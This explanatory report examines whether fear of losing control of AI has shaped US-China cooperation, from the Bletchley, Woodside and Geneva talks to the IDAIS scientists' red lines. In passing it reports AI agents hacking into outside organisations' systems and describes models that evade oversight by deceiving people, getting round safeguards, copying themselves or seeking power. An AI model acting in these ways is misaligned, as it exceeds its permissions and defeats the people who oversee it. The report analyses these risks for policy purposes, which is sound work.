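# Has concern about losing control of AI changed cooperation between the United States and China?

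## The claim that a shared danger brings rivals together, and how to test it

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers. Their companies compete to build frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national strength. Since 2023 many scientists and policy advocates have argued that AI systems could slip out of human control and would then threaten Americans and Chinese alike, so the two governments should work together against that danger even while they compete over nearly everything else. In this report, "the common-threat message" refers to this argument.

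The two governments have since signed summit declarations, held official talks, issued a statement on nuclear weapons and, in September 2026, agreed to create a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Over the same years, Washington tightened its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and companies on both sides kept developing AI. This record fits more than one explanation. Testing whether the common-threat message changed what either government did, and not only what it said, requires a definition of the danger, a reason to expect it to change rivals' behavior, and a way to tell this motive from others.

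### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily correct or stop them. There is no agreed definition much more precise than this. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers. The definitions differed on whether people could ever regain control, and on whether an AI system would have to surpass human intelligence to escape human control.

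Definitions of loss of control differ widely. The one in a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers, among other things, a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which a fairly ordinary software fault might cause. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety reserved the term for systems "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". Almost any AI safety rule addresses loss of control under the Senate wording, but very few do under the Shanghai wording.

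Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main case. In July 2026 the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations' sites. Both companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training, so the incidents probably fall near the bottom of this scale.

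Chinese usage of "loss of control" is looser. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the phrase and generally treats it as the opposite of control. "Control" can itself mean several things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from a Stanford University project, that "controllable" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese official who calls for "controllable" AI may therefore not be referring to the risk that a model evades its developers.

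Three other worries sit close to loss of control, and people often run them together with it.

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI for purposes such as cyberattacks or weapons, with the model doing what its user wants. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, treats this as a sign that the two powers are converging on catastrophic risk. The convergence it describes is mostly about misuse. Of the four dangers it lists, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and mass manipulation all chiefly involve people with bad intentions. Only the fourth, autonomous systems that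 operators cannot reliably control, is loss of control, and the commentary calls it the most debated. Misuse and loss of control do overlap, though. An agent that hacks a power company on its own and a criminal who directs the same agent produce much the same attack, so a single safeguard may work against both.

An agreement to prevent accidents in military systems may have nothing to do with the common-threat message, because nuclear powers had reasons to guard against accidental war long before anyone worried about advanced AI. Stix and colleagues note that in defence the phrase "loss of control" already has several meanings, including an adversary seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, and mishaps in air combat. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, worries that one side could mistake a false warning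 or an unintended cyber action for a deliberate attack. Xiao argues that distrustful governments would have little time to tell a fault from an attack and might retaliate. Even quite primitive software can cause this kind of accident.

Finally, a government may fear powerful AI because its rival will own it, even if the AI is perfectly controlled. That fear pushes policy the opposite way, towards building faster and keeping chips from the rival. The two fears can also combine, when a government worries that its rival will be the one to lose control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger of an uncontrollable model in an American lab that rushes a release under pressure from competitors and investors. The report cites no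 Chinese document for this inference. If it is right, Beijing could sincerely worry about loss of control and still conclude that only the Americans need to slow down.

### The argument, step by step

The idea that a common enemy would reconcile rivals is much older than AI. Its best-known modern version comes from November 1985, when US President Ronald Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva. Two weeks later, Reagan told pupils at a Maryland high school that he had privately remarked to Gorbachev how much easier their task would be if a species from another planet suddenly threatened the world (transcript, Reagan Library, 1985). In a 2009 interview, which Smithsonian Magazine recounts, Gorbachev recalled Reagan asking what he would do if someone from outer space attacked the United States: "Would you help us?" Gorbachev said he answered, "No doubt about it," and Reagan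 replied, "We too."

Not much followed from it. The summit produced no major treaty, and few people at the time saw it as a breakthrough, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified records. In the same school speech, Reagan refused to bargain away the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against ballistic missiles that alarmed Moscow. Gorbachev (1987) returned to the subject in a speech in Moscow. He declined to dispute the hypothesis, but said it might be too early to worry about such an invasion and that the danger to deal with was the nuclear one, which had already arrived.

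For AI, the common-threat message needs five things to be true.

1. The danger is real. Experts disagree widely on how likely severe loss of control is, and some find it implausible. The July 2026 incidents strengthened the case, and so did an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who warned that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.
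2. It would hit both countries. Xiao argues that AI risks do not stop at national borders, and points to the OpenAI agent that got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The message needs more than spillover, however. If the damage fell mainly on the country whose lab made the mistake, the other might simply watch.
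3. Neither country can remove it alone. Bessent more or less granted this on 8 September 2026 and drew the opposite conclusion: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, for its part, allows that some of the work needs no partner. The United States could publish its research on keeping AI under control without any Chinese reciprocity, and would benefit if Chinese developers adopted it.
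4. Leaders believe all this. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke publicly of AI "loss of control", the first time Xi is known to have applied the phrase to AI specifically. Arcesati still finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about what AI safety researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.
5. The belief changes policy. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, sees a real shift in Beijing's rhetoric and leaves open whether action will follow. A leader could accept every earlier step and still race, out of certainty that the other side will.

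The comparison with space invaders also has an important flaw. American and Chinese companies are building the AI, and both governments expect wealth and power from it, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev weren't building the invaders and would have gained nothing from their arrival. Nuclear weapons, Gorbachev's preferred subject, are the closer parallel, because each side wanted to keep the weapons that created the danger.

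### Why theory points both ways

Theories of international relations offer some support for the claim that a shared danger brings rivals together. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against threats, not simply against the strongest state. How threatening a state looks depends on its power, how near it is, how well it can attack and what others think it intends. Walt also found that ideology matters less than threat in the choice of allies, which is encouraging for a partnership between the United States and China.

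Yet Walt's theory concerns threats from other states. A future AI system that escapes its makers' control would have no territory, and officials can only guess at its abilities and aims. The rival government has an army, a cyber force and a record of hostile acts. By Walt's measures, each government has good reason to see the other as a greater threat than the AI, and to balance against the other.

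Joseph Grieco made the classic case for pessimism about cooperation in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that states worry about their relative position because no world government protects them from one another. In a passage that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco predicts that a state will refuse, leave or limit a cooperative arrangement if it thinks its partners gain more, even when it would gain a great deal itself. Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist case. For frontier AI, Snidal's concession may matter more than the dispute, because two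 countries lead the field, which is close to the two-actor case.

A little algebra shows how rivalry dilutes a shared danger. Suppose both countries are holding back, and one considers breaking away. Doing so would bring it an advantage *g* and cost the other country *h*. It would also raise the probability of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would cost each country *L*. A government that cares only about its own outcome keeps holding back as long as *pL* is greater than *g*. Now let it put some weight *r*, between 0 and 1, on its lead over the rival, and the remaining weight on its own outcome. The disaster hurts both equally, so it cancels out of the lead. The government now holds back only if

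(1 − *r*)*pL* > *g* + *rh*.

With *g* and *h* both at 10 and *pL* at 30, a government indifferent to its lead does better not to race, by 30 to 10. At *r* = 0.5 the two sides are level at 15, and any greater concern with the lead makes racing the better choice. At *r* = 1 no shared danger is large enough to prevent racing, unless the disaster would leave no lead to protect, as extinction would. The common-threat message is therefore strongest for strict loss of control, where the evidence is thinnest.

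Even a government that would rather hold back has to trust its rival to do the same, because if the rival keeps racing, stopping alone means falling behind while much of the danger remains. Political scientists call a related problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Bessent's remark on pausing fits this pattern. The Center for American Progress says the remark could be read hopefully, to mean that a Chinese offer to cooperate could change the American calculation, or to mean that such an offer would change nothing.

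### Four levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a sentence in a communiqué to scrapping a weapon. The four levels below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Both governments publicly affirm the same thing | The 1985 Geneva pledge to prevent an arms race in space |
| A standing process | Officials meet regularly, with a next date | The working group on slowing frontier AI that the Center for American Progress proposed |
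| Exchange of information | Each side tells the other something it would otherwise not learn | The "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings, from the same proposal |
| Costly restraint | A side gives up a capability, a sale or speed because of an agreement | The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up most missile defences |

Steps at the lower levels are easy to abandon. Fifteen months after Geneva, Gorbachev accused the US administration of scorning the pledge on space weapons. A step can also rank lower in practice than on paper. The Center for American Progress, which supports a red phone, mentions the "mixed history" of such lines between the United States and China.

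Costly restraint is the level that matters most for the common-threat message, because governments rarely give up something valuable for show. The Center for American Progress proposed five deliverables for the September 2026 talks: a hotline, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, a joint declaration in favour of publishing safety research, and a joint presidential statement. None of them would itself have obliged either country to slow down or give anything up, though the definition was meant to prepare for that. The think tank was trying to be realistic, and its proposals went no further than the third level.

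### What would show that the concern caused a step

Four kinds of evidence would link a given step toward cooperation to concern about losing control of AI: officials cite the concern, the timing fits, the step's content addresses the concern, and other motives predict the step less well.

Citation of the danger is the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. Lu notes that Chinese models are approaching the frontier and that Beijing must now engage with international worries about AI to be a credible global leader. A government in that position would talk about loss of control whether or not it was worried about it.

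The order of events can rule out some explanations. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents two months later, in July. The incidents may well have changed the agenda, but they cannot explain the decision to talk.

The content of a proposal is better evidence of whether it responds to concern about losing control. Joint tests for whether a model evades oversight, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a duty to report unexpected model behaviour would address that concern directly, while a protocol to keep models from terrorists would not. Many real proposals are harder to classify. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, which could mean attacks by criminals, by runaway agents or by both.

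The comparison with other motives, from fear of criminal hackers to trade bargaining, takes the most work, because one has to ask what each motive would have produced on its own. For example, media reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models, and Arcesati could not tell whether the reason was concern about alignment or fear of leaking technology. The details of such a rule would help to decide, because a government worried about losing control of its models would have reason to limit releases at home too, while one worried about leaks could restrict only foreign access.

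The weight of a statement also depends on who makes it. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, talks that mix officials with private experts Track 1.5, and talks among private experts only Track II. A Track II statement, such as the one from Shanghai, is good evidence of what scientists think but not of what a government will do. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments hold the power to act on it. Before crediting the scientists with a policy, one would want to see officials adopt their wording or proposals.

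Track I meetings are difficult to assess because each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and writes it for its own audience. A point that appears in both readouts is probably common ground. A point in only one shows what that government wanted people to hear, and the other government may have left it out as a polite refusal. The two sides were describing the September 2026 talks differently before they began. Bessent spoke of guardrails to keep powerful AI away from non-state actors, while Chinese state television wanted a line between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition", and wanted Washington to prove first that any rules would bind American companies.

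Accounts of the same conversation can differ even when nobody is quarrelling. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), the American record of the Geneva dinner on 19 November 1985, has Reagan telling the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that news of aliens approaching on Halley's Comet would unite the peoples of the world. Two weeks later, Reagan said he had told Gorbachev privately how much easier their job would be in such a case. Only Gorbachev's version, given 24 years after the dinner, has Reagan asking for help and promising it in return.

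## The first official steps, from Bletchley to the Geneva talks (2023 to mid-2024)

The first text on advanced AI that both the United States and China signed came out of a British summit. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom gathered governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of frontier models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited China, which many people in British politics thought was a mistake.

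### Bletchley

A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and a member of the same party, urged him to withdraw China's invitation, City A.M. reported in *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies, according to the London think tank Chatham House in *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered the critics on the summit's second day in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He argued that any serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers, and that those who had said China would never agree to a text were wrong.

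Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which mentions loss of control twice, in mild language. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could bring substantial risks through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would handle harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control".

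"Issues of control" is vague enough to cover every degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues later proposed. The signatories also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which is closer to the severe cases but doesn't link the harm to control. Sunak told the summit more bluntly that participants had examined risks up to "even losing control of AI completely". This was his interpretation as host, and neither Washington nor Beijing signed it.

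The promises were weaker still. Governments resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding frontier risks and, "as appropriate", to act on them. Each would write its own policies to suit its national circumstances. They would support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. No government promised to test a model, report an accident or refrain from building anything. Sunak said every country had also agreed to nominate experts for a report on the state of AI science, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. On the four levels, Bletchley produced shared words and the beginnings of a standing process, but among nearly thirty governments rather than directly between the United States and China.

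The second day went further. Ten governments, including the United States, and the EU met leading AI companies and backed a plan to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, does not list China as a participant. But China's science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended, The Japan Times (2023) reported, although he was missing from Britain's list, the handshakes and the group photograph.

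It is not clear whether Britain kept China out of the testing plan or China declined to join. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded" countries and might not be appropriate for China. But a Reuters story that Kontan republished as *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China did not agree to the testing proposal, and the science ministry declined to explain why. Either way, the United States joined the plan and China did not, and it was the first item that would have involved actual models.

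Wu's speech on the opening day called for cooperation on AI safety and a greater say for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024), a survey by a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, adds that Wu stressed keeping AI under human control. So a Chinese official did cite the danger. But China also had reason to want a part in writing the rules regardless of that danger, and it gave up nothing by signing the declaration. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke in the same opening session. Her department had tightened the controls on chip sales to China about two weeks earlier, and neither the summit nor the declaration changed them.

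### Woodside

Two weeks later, on 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at an estate in Woodside, California. It was Xi's first visit to the United States in six years, and both governments needed to show results. One result was an agreement to hold government talks on AI.

The two readouts describe that agreement differently. The American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) says they agreed to promote cooperation in several areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI". The Chinese readout doesn't use the words "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI. Xi mentioned AI alongside climate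 change, as an emerging field in which the two countries had common interests, and complained at some length about export controls, investment screening and sanctions.

Foreign minister Wang Yi's briefing that day suggests the same. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023) places the AI talks under global governance, next to climate, and the restored military contacts under security. In his press conference (White House, 2023), Biden instead grouped the AI talks with the military contacts. He listed expert talks on AI "risk and safety issues" third, after counternarcotics and the reopening of military channels, then spoke of managing competition so that it would not turn into conflict.

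The American and Chinese readouts shared only one point on AI, that officials would talk. Only the American readout said the talks would be about danger, and neither side mentioned loss of control.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, remembered more agreement in private. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Xi and Wang seemed convinced "at a conceptual level" that the technology required some cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. According to the same article, the Chinese leaders took the idea of an emergency line for AI seriously, but neither readout mentions one. Biden did announce that either president could call the other about any concern, an arrangement that was not specific to AI.

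DefenseScoop (2024), reporting on a later meeting of American and Chinese specialists in Thailand, quoted a speaker who said that Track II talks between private experts had helped to make AI one of the Woodside summit's results. This is plausible, since such groups had been meeting for some time, and scientists from China and the West had gathered at Ditchley Park in England only weeks before the summit. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, but only two had frontier safety as their main subject. So even if private talks did help, most of them were not mainly about losing control of AI.

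Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the presidents' November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, so the effort began before Woodside or close to it. Fear of an accident with nuclear weapons was therefore also part of the American agenda from the beginning, and it could have produced a promise of AI talks by itself. At Woodside, the two sides promised a standing process but set no date, named no officials and listed no topics.

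### Fourteen May in Geneva

It took six months to arrange a meeting, and by then Beijing's description of the talks had moved somewhat closer to the American one. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed "the technological risks of AI" as the first topic, followed by global governance and any other issue that concerned either side, which could include chips.

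Before the Geneva talks, US officials told reporters that the discussions would focus on risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and would not aim at particular results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Another preview, CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, quotes an official who ruled out technical collaboration or joint frontier research "in any matter" and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The United States had therefore excluded the subject China cared about most, along with much of the useful information the two sides could have exchanged.

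On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to a Bloomberg story in The Japan Times (2024). The story also reported that both sides stressed a wish to prevent nightmares such as a computer setting off a nuclear war. They issued no joint text. The White House (2024) issued a statement, and a department of the Chinese foreign ministry posted its own account on its WeChat blog. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account.

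| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, director-general for North America and Oceania at the foreign ministry |
| Also represented | Department of Commerce | Ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
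| Grievance | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| Wider aim | Global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A leading role for the United Nations |

The Chinese protest was worded more strongly in some versions. The official English summary, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), uses "repression" instead of "pressure". The American and Chinese accounts both describe the atmosphere as constructive, and both sides said they had explained their views on the risks of AI and how to govern it. Neither account mentions loss of control. The closest references are the American insistence on AI that is safe and trustworthy and the Chinese insistence on AI that is "beneficial, safe, and fair", but these terms are broad enough to cover many other concerns.

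Loss of control came up at the Geneva talks, but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times two years later that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, attributes the mismatch to who each side sent. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted.

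These accounts deserve some caution because the detailed ones come from Americans, and no comparable Chinese version has appeared. The attendees remember the American delegation arriving with high hopes, although its officials had told reporters not to expect results. The lists of agencies also fit Singer's contrast only loosely, because two diplomats and security officials led the American side, and four Chinese bodies responsible for technology or industry had people at the table. The difference may have been in the individuals or their instructions. But the main point, that Beijing's representatives used the meeting to talk about chips, is consistent with the protest they published.

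If the attendees are right, the Geneva talks were the most direct test yet of the message that AI is a common threat. American officials warned that AI might escape human control, and the Chinese officials replied, in effect, that this risk was theoretical while the export controls were already in place. A Chinese government that feared runaway AI would have had good reason to press the Americans about it, since American companies were well ahead. Sullivan explains the response by saying that Beijing wanted AI in factories and services, expected less from human-level general AI than Washington did, and so found misalignment and loss of control abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. Remler thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different goal, and that its claims of ignorance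 about the risks were not credible.

Chinese leaders had already been talking about human control of AI for months. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of human control and of "red lines" that AI must not cross, according to Concordia AI's survey, published on the day of the Geneva talks. In March Wang Yi listed human control among the things that AI governance must ensure. By the survey's count, nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety had appeared over the previous half year, up from about six. The delegation's reported reaction suggests that, although leaders raised the idea with international audiences and scientists worked on it, it was not yet a priority for the officials who dealt with the United States.

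The American side was not fully convinced either. In a 2025 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said that risks such as a robot apocalypse were "too imponderable at the moment" and that security, economic and social problems deserved more immediate attention. Sullivan took the larger danger seriously, but also wanted the United States to reach the most powerful AI first and saw the chip controls as a means to that end. From Beijing's point of view, the US government was asking China to treat advanced AI as a shared danger while trying to keep China from building it. This gave Chinese officials some reason for suspicion, and according to Sullivan they tend to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

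The Geneva talks put the Woodside promise into practice, but no second meeting followed. They reached the second of the four levels only if a single meeting counts as a process. They barely reached the third, because each side explained its policies and, as far as either has disclosed, told the other little that was not already public. Sullivan calls the results insignificant, though the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

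### Seoul and the United Nations

One week after the Geneva talks, on 21 and 22 May 2024, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the follow-up to Bletchley in Seoul, with the same two-tier design. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley, adopted the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. China was not part of that session. It joined the ministers' meeting on the second day, where the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but it did not sign.

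The ministerial statement describes loss of control more plainly than any other text of this period. The signatories recognised that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work towards thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe unless its developer took precautions. China had accepted the phrase "issues of control" at Bletchley six months earlier, but it did not sign this more specific statement.

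China may have had reasons other than the wording for not signing at Seoul. It had also stayed out of Bletchley's testing plan, which was about procedure, and had told the Americans in Geneva that it wanted the United Nations to lead. The summit series was run by American allies and excluded China from its smaller, more important session, which made it an unattractive place to sign anything. The only notable Chinese signature came from a company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which joined 15 other firms in voluntary commitments to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it within them. On paper that is a form of costly restraint, but the companies made these promises to the public, with no agreement between Washington and Beijing behind them, and the two governments did not agree even on shared wording at Seoul.

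The United States and China had more success at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. According to Concordia AI's summary, the first part deals with development and the digital divide, while later provisions encourage testing, outside reporting of misuse and sharing information about risks. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It mentions human oversight in the sense of letting people review or appeal against automated decisions, but it does not address models that resist their developers.

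On 1 July the Assembly adopted, again by consensus, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their capacity to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. It focuses on developing countries' access to training, infrastructure and technology. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats use for, among other things, an end to export controls. The resolution mentions neither export controls nor loss of control of AI.

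The United States and China each supported the other's resolution even in a bad year for relations. But the language they both endorsed mostly expresses a wish to spread the benefits of AI. Both governments were courting the same developing countries for their votes and markets, and neither could easily risk looking like the one opposing AI for poorer nations. That motive explains both co-sponsorships without the common-threat message, and it fits the contents of the resolutions much better.

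### Why Geneva had no second round

Biden left office in January 2025 without another round of the AI dialogue. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published a month after the first round, recorded that it had ended with no joint statement, decisions or deliverables, so officials had no unfinished task that required them to meet again. In their readouts, the White House spoke of keeping lines of communication open and the Chinese side reaffirmed what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco, but neither gave a date for another meeting.

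The deeper obstacle was that the two governments wanted to discuss different things. Washington offered to talk about risk but not chips, which were Beijing's main reason to come. One possible solution was for the United States to loosen chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer calls this trade "chips for safety", notes that it was rejected in 2024 and thinks it should have been rejected in 2026 too. It would have required the Americans to give up something they saw as essential to their lead in return for promises they had little means of checking, but without it the dialogue was of limited use to the Chinese.

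Because of how the 2024 meeting stalled, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. This would probably have improved the conversation in 2024, but it would not have changed the instructions that each delegation brought from its capital.

The wider relationship between the two countries made the talks harder. A week after they took place, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a dialogue on AI could not be fully separated from the general state of relations, and saw China's protest over restrictions as a sign of this. On the day of the Geneva meeting, the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

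The talks began less than six months before an American election, which left little time for progress and gave Beijing little reason to offer concessions to an administration that might soon be gone. Biden and Xi reached one more agreement on AI, about nuclear weapons, which they announced in Peru in November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the election. Sullivan says that the outgoing team advised Trump's team to take up the dialogue, and that the new administration did not seem particularly interested.

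## Scientists' dialogues on red lines (2023 to 2026)

The official US-China dialogue on AI met once between the Woodside summit and the spring of 2026. Scientists from China and the West met five times between October 2023 and April 2026, and signed a joint statement each time. These meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), produced a list of red lines, things that no AI system should be allowed to do. It is the most specific such list that Chinese and American experts have agreed on.

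Four computer scientists convened the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum runs it and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI. The meetings are Track II, or unofficial, so their statements affected policy only if officials later drew on them.

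### Ditchley and the Beijing list

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. About twenty people signed the statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. It is dated 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, and is much blunter than the declaration the governments signed. The scientists warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", while the Bletchley Declaration refers to "issues of control".

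IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments require developers to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and submit the most advanced ones to outside audits. The signatories also wanted red lines, which they did not specify, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

The list came five months later, when the group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, as co-host. About two dozen people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Signatories from Chinese industry included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines and describes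 the list as non-exhaustive.

1. Copying or improving itself. No system should be able to do either without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Because the wording requires assistance as well as approval, a lab could not simply authorise a model to build its successor and walk away.
2. Seeking power. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
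3. Helping to develop weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A person who uses a model as an assistant in a hack would not cross this line.
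5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Self-copying, power-seeking and deception are loss-of-control risks. Help with weapons is misuse, and an autonomous cyberattack could be either, depending on whether anybody ordered it. The other bans depend on the ban on deception, since regulators cannot rely on tests that a model can fool. The ban on power-seeking is the weakest because "unduly" is not defined, and any AI agent that acquires accounts, money or computing time for its user gains a little influence.

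The signatories wanted governments to start registering large models and training runs immediately. They proposed that a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its rules met a common standard. Developers would have had to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, and companies and government funders were asked to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. Accepting all of this would have been costly restraint, and neither the United States nor China did so.

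On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which does not name them. Two months later, according to American accounts, the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed runaway AI as academic. It is easy to express enthusiasm in front of famous guests, and the officials who met the scientists were probably not the ones who wrote the delegation's instructions.

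### Venice and Shanghai

When the group met in Venice in September 2024, it added no red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is mostly about how states could keep the Beijing red lines from being crossed. About thirty people signed it, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. It proposes that national safety authorities agree in advance on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the design is safe. They would also watch for early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that show a model may be nearing a red line.

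The signatories also wanted governments to fund research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI, for example through independent audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. This was the most useful addition for rivals that cannot simply trust each other to hold back. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was relatively vague about the risks, a fair criticism if one reads the statement without the Beijing list.

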